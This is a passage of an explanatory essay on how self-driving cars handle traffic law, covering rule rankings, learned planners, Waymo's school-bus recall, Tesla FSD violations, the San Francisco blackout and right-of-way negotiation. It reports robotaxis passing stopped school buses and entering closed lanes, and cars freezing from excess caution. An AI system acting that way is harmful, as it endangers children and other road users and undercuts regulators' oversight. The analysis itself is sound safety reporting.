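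Censi and colleagues ran a similar test on the planner for their research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane. Both rulebooks gave top priority to getting past the obstacle. When staying in the lane ranked second, the planner passed within the lane, closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule required. When clearance ranked second, it crossed the line to leave more room.

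A strict ranking ignores how badly each rule is broken. If the target clearance is 1 m and squeezing by would leave 95 cm, a rulebook that ranks clearance first makes the car cross the line to gain 5 cm. The planner that Gerdes and Thornton simulated added up weighted penalties, so it could accept a small violation of one rule to avoid a large violation of another. Weights avoid some choices like this, but they also let enough small gains in convenience outweigh a safety rule, which a ranking prevents. Censi and colleagues allow a mixture, in which rules of equal rank can share a weighted score.

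Another of their experiments shows how much can depend on the order of the rules. The test fed the planner false detections of two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, when the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so a collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

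Censi and colleagues concluded that engineers should not settle such priorities by themselves, and that rankings concerning safety and liability belong in public regulation after public debate. Their production code had about 15 rules, but they estimated that fully covering traffic law in Massachusetts or Singapore, including details such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups.

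A programmer can also handle the van without ranking, by writing the exception for obstructions in Pennsylvania's statute into the rule: do not cross the line unless an obstruction makes it necessary and nothing is coming. Going round the van then scores 0 on the line rule and wins under both rankings. In Germany the solid line is itself a traffic sign, number 295, with its own legal text. An analysis of it in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) argues that programmers should encode the rule behind the marking, not the paint. Manas and another colleague have built layers of exceptions for this purpose, including one that lets a car cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution".

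Ranking traffic rules and writing exceptions into them can produce exactly the same movement on the road, but only under the first method is the car recorded as breaking a rule, a low-ranked one. A company's count of its own violations therefore depends partly on how its programmers wrote the exceptions. Exceptions also bring back the problem of open texture, since someone still has to decide what counts as necessary or cautious.

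### Learning from drivers who break the rules

A learned planner may contain no formula for stop signs. In imitation learning, the most common method, engineers train a network on recorded driving until its output matches what the human driver did next. The network learns a rule to the extent that the drivers followed it. Nearly all drivers stop at red lights, so a network trained on them will learn to stop. If the drivers in the recordings rolled through stop signs, it would learn that too. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, point out that people must pass a knowledge test to get a licence and that these models have no equivalent.

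In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) looked for rule-breaking in four large collections of recordings that researchers use to train driving software. Depending on the collection, 0.8% to 6.3% of road users went faster than 14 m/s (31 mph), and 0.04% to 1.8% crossed a solid line.

These figures are rough. Kurenkov and colleagues applied the 14 m/s threshold everywhere instead of looking up posted limits, so a lawful driver on a fast road counts as speeding and someone doing 30 mph in a 20 mph zone does not. They also applied German rules to recordings made largely in other countries. Some of the data is plainly wrong, with cars recorded at almost 100 m/s (220 mph).

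The denominators also make the violation rates misleading. In three of the collections, only 0.01% to 0.04% of road users came closer to a cyclist than the 1.5 m that German law requires when overtaking in town, but most road users in the recordings never went near a cyclist. Among the distances recorded close to cyclists in those three collections, more than a quarter were under 1.5 m. That share overstates the problem, because Kurenkov and colleagues measured distance at every moment and not only during overtaking. Roadside observers, who know the local limit and can see the junction, can get better counts. The study does show that training data contains both violations and measurement errors, and that a network trained only to match the data cannot identify which examples to ignore.

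Rules that rarely matter are a separate problem, because the recordings contain few examples of them. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated test covering 34 traffic signs, with an automatic checker for each. Its scenes are designed to make disobeying the sign advantageous. In some, the shortest route to the destination runs down a prohibited road. A planner succeeds if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Three learned planners succeeded in 2.9% to 5.9% of cases, though one of them reached its destination 74% of the time.

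Those scores were so low largely because the planners had no explicit access to the rules. They show that a planner can be skilled at driving without knowing the signs. Smirnova and colleagues then gave one of the planners the signs as an input and trained it on about 29,000 examples of lawful driving. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, and it broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of the test scenes. In a quarter of all the scenes it obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination, which accounted for most of its remaining failures.

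Smirnova and colleagues did slightly better with a simpler approach, adding hand-written constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to the original planners. With these constraints, even a basic car-following program succeeded 76.9% of the time, and the best learned planner reached 80%. For posted signs, a few explicit instructions worked as well as thousands of examples. The test gave every planner the signs as clean data, so it doesn't measure whether a camera would have spotted them. Each scene also focused on a single rule.

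A planner's training goals can also leave out the law. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) adapted a planner from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. Copies of the planner practised against one another on a map of the new city. The training rewarded the planner for reaching its goal, penalised it for collisions and for leaving the road, and kept it close to the original planner, which had learned from human drivers. The adapted planner reached its goal in over 90% of test scenes, up from 42%, and drove more like local people. No part of the reward concerned traffic law, and neither of the two main measures of success counted violations.

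### Adding the law back

Recent work tries to combine learned planners with written rules. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model to imitate expert driving in a simulator. They then had it propose several actions for each scene and rewarded those that passed checks taken from the Highway Code, while penalising departures from the expert's actions. The share of checks it passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%.

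The 97.6% pass rate measures compliance with Dagda and colleagues' reading of three parts of the Highway Code, which they simplified in reasonable ways. The Code advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions. The researchers set a speed for each factor (road layout, other road users, weather and visibility) and took the lowest. For following distance, they multiplied a normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors, so a wet road in poor visibility requires no more room than the worse of the two conditions alone. The check for giving way to pedestrians tests whether the car has begun the required slowing, not whether the pedestrian got across. The model recorded no violations of that check, but it was choosing actions for recorded scenes and never had to continue driving from the results of its own choices.

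Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, offer a way to avoid writing every rule by hand. Jian and colleagues split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a model which of 227 tags for road features and situations, such as a T-junction, applied to each. With plain prompting, the model found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were correct. For example, when a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" although the text mentioned neither. After ordinary fine-tuning, 87% of the tags it chose were correct, but it found only 39% of the correct tags. Jian and colleagues' own method, which gives the model a short learned prompt for each tag, found 95% of the correct tags, and 76% of the tags it chose were correct.

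A car that misses a provision may break the law, and one that applies too many will slow down or refuse to turn for no reason. The model in this experiment had eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes.

In *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), one language model turns a regulation into a program and another checks whether the program matches the text. This repeats until the second model approves the program and it compiles. The compiler will catch broken code, but the process won't detect the error if both models misread an exception in the same way. Manas and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a car to rely on a model that may invent rules or misread exceptions. They describe a safer option, in which legal experts write the rules in restricted English and ordinary software converts them to logic the same way each time.

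### Are written rules at least easier to check?

Even granting most of this, one could still argue that the law is easier for machines because engineers can check explicit rules line by line, which nobody can do for social skill. There is good evidence for this. In the traffic-sign test, a planner's overall driving score was almost no guide to whether it obeyed signs and arrived; across nine planners, the two were slightly negatively correlated. Only a separate checker for each sign exposed the failures and identified which signs were responsible. Social behaviour has no comparable test. Wang and colleagues could measure how closely their planner resembled human drivers, but that score can't be used to identify which pedestrian's wave the car misread.

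But a checker compares the car's behaviour with the encoded rule, which may not match the law. The same rolling stop can pass if the threshold for "stopped" is 0.5 m/s and fail if it is 0.1 m/s. A checker also needs correct facts about the scene. Robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses even though the law was clear.

Obeying some traffic laws also takes social skill. To give way as the law requires, a car has to judge what a pedestrian or another driver is about to do. In the traffic-sign test, the retrained planner obeyed 96.6% of signs overall but only about 81% at crosswalks and roundabouts, which together accounted for over a third of its violations. Explicit rules therefore help machines most with speed limits and no-entry signs, and less when obeying the rule depends on what other people do.

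Writing down even a vague rule makes it easier to correct than a learned habit. If a manufacturer's code treats half the speedometer reading as a sufficient distance, a regulator who thinks this too short on a wet road can point to the number and demand a different one. A planner that learned its following distance from thousands of hours of human driving has no single number to change.

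## Recognising that a rule applies: school buses, red lights and dark signals

US regulators have spent much of the past year investigating Waymo and Tesla over cars that broke two traffic rules that need almost no interpretation: stop at a red light, and stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. If written rules suit machines, these should suit them best.

Obeying even a simple traffic signal takes several steps. The car must detect the signal, read its state and decide whether it applies to the car's lane and direction. It must then keep obeying when another rule or road user gives it a reason to go. Failures at different steps look much the same to a bystander.

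### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In Texas, they must also stay stopped as long as the bus shows its signals: flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a small stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a gate on the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them.

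The stop sign in the last section took two formulas. This rule takes one:

always (bus is showing its stop signals → car is not passing the bus)

The school bus rule is simpler because the bus signals when cars must stop and when they may go, so engineers don't have to decide how long a stop should last. Texas exempts oncoming traffic on a divided road, and a map can show whether the road is divided.

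On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing arm extended. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then swung right to clear the front corner of the bus. It turned left across the front, past the crossing arm and near children who were getting off, and then drove along the whole left side of the bus, past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October based on this one incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought others had probably done the same.

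Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The software had a second rule against blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way.

This second rule had been in the software for some time without causing trouble. The passes began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. The new predictions led the software to treat the car as an obstruction when it was only waiting for children.

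In rulebook terms, the software ranked keeping out of a bus's way above staying stopped for it. The first rule was also too broad, since a bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to move and so can't be held up. Neither rule was vague, and the engineers had not misread the law. The fault surfaced when they changed the software that predicts behaviour, which the common argument expects to be the difficult part.

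Waymo caught the problem itself, but only after the release was on public streets. Its earliest known case also dates from 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on before the stop arm retracted. Waymo doesn't say whether this was the Atlanta incident, and the two descriptions differ slightly. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November they installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars, so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

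### Counting the violations in Austin

Most of what outsiders know comes from Austin, where the school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. The cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The human drivers' share means little without data on how often each kind of car meets a stopped bus.

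Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reported that the district wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025 about 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car stopped briefly, then set off while a student was crossing the road. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that the software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

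Later violations are harder to explain away. In early December the district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. By mid-January the total was 24, although Education Week (2026) gave it as 23 later that month. So four or five more cases had been reported in the eight weeks since the letter. If three of those weeks were holidays, that is about one per school week. This is somewhat fewer than before, but the numbers are too small to show much.

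Published counts often omit their dates. In November 2026, news stories were still giving Austin's total as 19, a figure then a year old. One of them, Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, placed all 19 incidents after the fix. That can't be right, because Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, was already citing 19 in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent a week after the fix went in. Reports give Atlanta's total as either six or nine. Education Week's count of nine goes back to May 2025, and any incidents before the August release must have had some other cause.

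The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo declined. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but accepted that their behaviour around buses should be better. According to the recall report, the car's sensors for detecting people were still fully working as it drove past the bus.

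This argument has some merit. The law makes every driver stop partly because human drivers miss children, and a car with sensors facing in all directions may miss fewer. But a bus hides children from sensors as well as from eyes, and a child who has learned that traffic stops for the bus may not look before crossing. The law also requires drivers to stop however well they can see.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

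*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls. It describes a case in Austin at about 7:55 on 12 January 2026, a clear, dry morning. A school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way.

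The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed on the Waymo's side of the road before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed in all, and nobody crashed.

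The recall doesn't cover this failure. The car had stopped as the law requires, and it would have stayed within the law if nobody had answered. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant got it wrong or how the car's software interpreted the bus, except that it was uncertain enough to trigger a query. Its account mentions no check that might have caught the mistake. Koopman's doubt about the line between advising and driving applies here, because the assistant's one-word answer decided what the car did. Waymo says its cars may reject an assistant's suggestion, but this one did not.

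How much weight a car should give such an answer depends on its own evidence. Suppose that assistants are right 99% of the time, and that the car's cameras give a 90% chance that the bus signals are on. In 1,000 such scenes, the signals are on in 900, and the assistant wrongly says "No" in 9 of them. They are off in 100, and the assistant correctly says "No" in 99. So 9 of the 108 "No" answers are wrong, or one in twelve. If the cameras give a 50% chance, only one "No" in 100 is wrong. These figures are invented, but they show that a reliable assistant's "No" can still be a poor reason to move when the car has good evidence that the signals are on. Waiting for a bus to finish loading usually takes a minute or so, so it is reasonable for the car to ask twice.

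On 3 December, before the January incident, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what part remote assistance played around school buses and what criteria the car or the assistant could use to decide to proceed. It also asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a violation rate.

### Did the recall work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall has fixed the problem. NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that most of them came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to a Reuters story reprinted in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is withholding the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot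 Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents came after the fix establishes that the fix did not end the violations, but not whether they became rarer. The faulty release was on most of the fleet for about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards may be several times longer. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before and 15 in six school months afterwards, 60% would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved.

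It also does not establish the cause. The January case shows that a car could still pass a bus even if the remedy worked as Waymo described, so NHTSA is asking both what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate.

Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging if true, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and Waymo's earliest known case did not result in one. School buses also run much less over the summer, so only about five or six of the eight months from March to November had normal school traffic. The NTSB is still investigating.

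### Tesla, red lights and the wrong side of the road

Waymo's faults arose in cars with no driver. With Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver can correct the system before it breaks a rule, so the violations that reach regulators are those the driver didn't stop in time and some that the driver caught and reported.

NHTSA opened its inquiry on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.88 million cars. It lists 58 reports, which include 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. The reports fall into three groups, and some incidents belong to more than one.

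| What the car did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Went through a red light, or failed to stop or stay stopped for it | 18 complaints, 1 media report, 6 crash reports |
| Entered or tried to enter oncoming lanes, crossed a double yellow line, or turned the wrong way past signs | 18 complaints, 2 media reports, 2 crash reports |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane for going straight | 6 complaints, 1 media report, 4 crash reports |

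The red-light complaints include cars that did not stop fully, cars that stopped and then went while the light was still red, and cars whose screens showed the wrong signal. If the screen showed the wrong colour, the system had probably misread the light. If it showed red and the car went anyway, the fault lay in the later planning stage. At junctions with a separate light for each lane, a system can also read every light correctly but follow the wrong one. The cars in the third row of the table did something similar, making movements that were legal from the next lane.

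NHTSA has not said which of these happened. Its one strong clue is that several red-light incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a local cause, such as the position of the lights or an error in the map. The agency understands that Tesla has since acted on the Joppa problem, but doesn't say how. If Tesla only corrected its data for that junction, the problem could still occur at others with the same layout.

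NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing details on 3 December 2025. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the system classified the lights, signs and lane markings, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, what movement the system planned and what it showed the driver. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, though some may describe the same incident.

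NHTSA is also asking whether the driver had a fair chance to intervene, which depends heavily on what the car does. If a car waiting at a red light sets off at 2 m/s² and the driver brakes at 8 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, the car travels about 2.3 m before the brakes go on and 0.6 m more before it stops, probably short of the crossing traffic. If the car instead drifts into the oncoming lane at 20 m/s with another car approaching at the same speed, the gap between them closes by 60 m in the same 1.5 seconds. Some reports describe a move into an opposing lane with little notice and little opportunity to intervene. Telling drivers to pay attention is a reasonable safeguard against a car setting off at a red light, but a poor one against a car drifting into oncoming traffic.

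The inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation in December 2025. The next stage would be an engineering analysis, in which the agency studies a suspected defect more closely before deciding whether to seek a recall. That upgrade does not appear among the investigations NHTSA opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026. People outside Tesla can't calculate a violation rate from the 80 reports, because they don't know how many red lights the system encountered or how many violations drivers prevented or never reported. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven with the system on.

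Two later cases fall outside those 80 reports. In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Tesla Model 3 had run a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's own data confirmed driver assistance was on. The record doesn't show whether the system was Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system. If it wasn't built to respond to stop signs, it didn't fail to recognise one, though the result is just as bad if the driver expected it to stop.

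The other case concerns Tesla's driverless taxis, which have no supervising driver. In October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing an outside petition alleging that they speed in active school zones, and it put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). NHTSA may reject the petition. If the allegation is true, the cars are breaking the kind of rule that a computer checks most easily. But the lower limit in a school zone often applies only at certain hours or while a beacon is flashing, so the car must recognise that the zone is active before it can compare its speed with the limit.

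### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. California requires drivers to stop at a dead signal, as they would at a four-way stop, and go on when it is safe. Waymo's software includes this rule, but that evening some of its cars stood still in the middle of traffic at dark junctions. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked the company why.

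Waymo (2026) replied that its cars sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed through a junction with dark signals, and wait for an answer. This is a sensible precaution for a single dead light. A dark signal emits no light for the car to detect, so it can look much like one that is hidden, washed out by the sun or facing another road. If the car treats a working red light as a dead one, it may pull out into cross traffic that has a green.

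The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At around 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

A little arithmetic shows how a system like this can go from coping to failing quite suddenly. Suppose N cars each drive for T minutes between questions, and S assistants take s minutes over each answer. The cars send N / T questions a minute, and the assistants can deal with S / s. If the first number is comfortably below the second, cars get answers promptly. If it is above, each car waits until its turn comes round, and the average wait, including the answer itself, settles at

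wait = N·s / S − T

If Waymo's roughly 70 assistants serve 500 cars and take 30 seconds per answer, they can answer 140 questions a minute. If each car has a question every four minutes, 125 arrive a minute and there is little delay. If the lights of another district fail and each car has a question every two minutes, 250 arrive a minute and the average wait is about 1.6 minutes. If the streets are also chaotic and each answer takes a minute, the wait is about five minutes. Apart from the 70, these numbers are only illustrations, and the real assistants also had to help cars in the rest of the country.

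Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or longer in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo said that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest, at most 63, ended with a person coming to move it. First responders had to move cars in two instances that Waymo knew of.

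The 96% covers cars that nobody had to come out and collect, but the software did not necessarily solve the problem alone. Under the commission's definition, these cars needed help, and in many cases the help was presumably an assistant's answer. Waymo disputes how well the definition works in practice, because establishing whether help was necessary takes an expert review of each stop. It also points out that the 1,593 include stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so fewer cars were stuck at dark signals. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo's reply gave no durations. It also gave no count of the dark junctions that its cars crossed without difficulty.

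Waymo's cars averaged nearly two long stops each on one extraordinary day. This is still a rare look at how much a fleet can depend on remote help, information the companies would not disclose to Senator Markey's office.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in cars' queries about dead signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer queries. This second change addresses the cause, because a single signal that looks dark may be working, but during a district-wide power cut it is almost certainly dead. Human drivers make the same inference when they notice that the shop windows are dark too. The car must still take its turn with other road users at the junction, which requires different skills.

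### Repairs that pull against each other

These failures need different fixes. A car that misreads a red light needs better perception or a better way to match lights to lanes. The fix in the school-bus recall was to put two instructions in the right order. The January pass needed a check on the assistant's answer, and the San Francisco stoppages needed fewer questions or more people to answer them.

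Some of these conflict. Waymo could make the January mistake less likely by requiring two assistants to agree before a car passes anything that looks like a school bus, but extending that requirement to dark signals would double the assistants' work in a power cut. Letting cars rely more on their own cameras would shorten the queues but lead to more of the errors described in the Tesla complaints. The sensible policy probably varies by rule, because a car that wrongly waits behind a parked bus delays nearby traffic by a minute, while a few dozen cars waiting at junctions can block a district and hold up fire engines.

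Some repairs may also be too narrow to last. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 30 November Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. The other recall that day was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to.

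## Taking turns with other drivers

When a traffic light goes dark, the junction becomes an all-way stop, where drivers stop and then cross one at a time. In most American states the driver who stopped first goes first, and if two stop together, the one on the right does. That rule is easy to program, but it assumes that everyone stops and that drivers on different roads agree about who stopped first.

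Simpler priority rules also leave drivers unsure what others will do. Where two equal roads cross in Sweden, the law gives priority to traffic from the right. Researchers described ten such crossings to 1,276 Swedish drivers and asked how often they would yield at each. The law affected the answers, but so did the width of the roads and the other driver's behaviour. The drivers fell into four groups: those who said they rarely yielded, those who said they always did, those who said they mostly followed the law, and those whose answers varied from junction to junction. People may not drive the way they answer surveys, but a driver can't tell from the law alone which kind of driver is approaching.

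### How drivers show what they are about to do

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) defines an interaction as a situation in which an observer can interpret the behaviour of at least two road users as influenced by the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. A pedestrian who waits while a driver goes past without slowing or looking is not interacting with that driver, because both have to adapt and only the pedestrian has. Two drivers on crossing roads at a working traffic light aren't interacting either, according to *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), because the light controls who goes and neither driver usually influences the other. Drivers have to negotiate mainly where no light does this for them: at all-way stops, at merges, and at unprotected left turns, where a driver turns across oncoming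 traffic without a green arrow.

The table lists some of the signals drivers use and, for each, another reason a driver might do the same thing. Most of the signals come from research that Markkula and colleagues reviewed.

| What the driver does | What others usually take it to mean | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes early and clearly | You go | The driver is looking for an address |
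| Speeds up | I'm going first | The driver hasn't seen you |
| Creeps forward from a stop | I'm about to go | The driver needs a better view |
| Flashes the headlights | You go | I'm going |
| Follows closely | Speed up or move over | The driver isn't paying attention |

Some countries try to reduce the ambiguity by law. Austria requires a driver who gives up priority to signal it, according to *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021). Elsewhere, drivers communicate mostly through how they move their cars. In a 2024 article for The Conversation, Barry Brown, whose videos appeared at the start, named five basic elements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine these to make offers, accept them and show urgency.

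When a driver brakes matters as much as the braking itself. Suppose you are waiting to turn left, and an oncoming driver 50 m from the junction, travelling at 13 m/s (29 mph), intends to stop and let you go. If the driver brakes at once, a gentle 1.7 m/s² is enough, and you can soon see the car slowing. A driver who prefers to brake at 4 m/s² needs only 21 m, so the car covers the first 29 m at full speed. For those 2.2 seconds it looks exactly like a car that isn't going to stop. Both drivers yield safely, but the second gives you no chance to use that time to start your turn. A planner designed only to stop comfortably before the line may well brake late, as the second driver does.

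### The car that waited for everyone to stop

In a 2009 test, Google's self-driving car could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they didn't. Richtel and Dougherty (2015) reported this in *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* in The New York Times, and ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* summarises it.

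A small model shows how long such a car might wait. Suppose it will go only after the next driver to arrive has stopped fully, and that 20% of drivers do. The chance that exactly k cars go first is 0.8^k × 0.2, and the average is

average number of cars that go first = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

If one car arrives every six seconds, the first to stop fully is on average the fifth, which arrives after half a minute. Some waits are much longer, and about one time in nine, at least ten cars go first. If only 5% of drivers stop fully, the average number of cars that go first rises to 19. These percentages are illustrations, and on a quiet street the self-driving car could go when nobody was coming.

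The Google car's caution was justified, because a driver who is still rolling may not yield. Counting cars at walking pace as stopped would have helped somewhat, but the larger problem was that other drivers were also watching the Google car. A car that stays still after its turn has come seems to be giving way, so the next driver rolls through, which makes the first car wait longer.

By 2011, Google's engineers had programmed their car to creep forward a little if other drivers didn't let it take its turn, to show that it was about to go. Chris Urmson, a leader of the project, said the car could not drive in the real world without such behaviour. The engineers were still adjusting this behaviour when *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you* (Groden, 2015) reported that Google wanted its cars to creep at stop signs and pause less often. Urmson had called the cars "a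 little more cautious than they need to be".

Some game theory helps to explain why creeping works. Two drivers who arrive together are playing what game theorists call chicken: each would rather go than wait, but the worst result is for both to go. Suppose that waiting costs three seconds if the other driver goes, and five if both wait. If both go, the result is a near miss or a bump, which we can count as equal to 1,000 seconds of delay. If p is the probability that the other driver goes, then

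cost of going = 1000p

cost of waiting = 3p + 5(1 − p)

Going is the better choice only when p is below 5/1002, or about 0.5%, so a driver should be about 99.5% sure that the other one will wait before going. Two strangers who have just pulled up are much less sure than that.

Creeping forward is a low-risk way to find out whether another driver is waiting for you. At 1 m/s, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard stops within 0.6 m, so a wrong guess does little harm. Suppose that when you nudge forward, a driver who means to wait holds still 90% of the time, and a driver who means to go holds still 10% of the time. If you start at even odds and the other car holds still, you can be 90% sure that its driver is waiting. If it holds still again after a second nudge, you can be 98.8% sure, and after a third, 99.9%. The real gain is smaller because successive nudges aren't independent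 evidence, but the example shows why people edge out in stages. The nudge must also be big enough for the other driver to see, and in one of Brown's 2017 clips it wasn't.

Creeping only partly replaces what human drivers do. John Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin, told the Times that drivers make agreements about right of way through eye contact, and asked, "Where are the eyes in an autonomous vehicle?"

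### The bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016 a Google Lexus made the opposite mistake. It was in the right-hand lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View, planning to turn right, and had moved to the edge of the lane to pass cars waiting at a red light. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. When the light turned green, it let a few cars pass, then began moving back towards the middle of the lane as a city bus came up from behind. The car was doing less than 2 mph and the bus about 15 when the car's left front struck the side of the bus. Nobody was hurt.

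The car had seen the bus, and its software "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it", according to Google's monthly report, quoted in Worth's *Google Crashes Self-Driving Car and Everyone Is OK with That*. The test driver expected the same. The accident report, reprinted in Crowe's *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (2016), says the test driver noticed the bus about three seconds before contact. At 15 mph a bus covers 20 m in three seconds, and it can stop in 14 m with a one-second reaction and gentle braking of 3 m/s². So the bus driver may well have had room to stop, though possibly not if the car started moving late in those three seconds. Google guessed that the bus driver thought the car would stay put. That is easy to believe, since a car moving at under 2 mph beside some sandbags looks much like a parked one.

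Google accepted some responsibility and pointed out that people misread each other like this "every day". It then changed the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than cars do. The change is sensible, but it only corrects the forecast for large vehicles. Unlike the car in 2009, which didn't rely on anyone's cooperation, this one relied on cooperation that it didn't get. Researchers who work on planning have also struggled with whether to count on other drivers to cooperate.

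### Planning around people who react

The simplest way to plan is to predict where everyone else will go, treat those predictions as fixed, and find a path through whatever space remains. This implicitly assumes that other people will not react to the car. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described how a robot that plans this way in a dense crowd finds no safe path and stops, which they called the freezing robot problem.

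The same thing happens in merging. Suppose traffic in the next lane is moving at 10 m/s, with 20 m from the front of one car to the front of the next. If the planner can predict each driver's speed only to within 2 m/s either way, then after four seconds the front of each car could be anywhere along a 16 m stretch. With the car's 4.5 m length added, its possible positions cover 20.5 m. That is more than the 20 m spacing, so the predictions for neighbouring cars overlap and the lane appears to have no gap.

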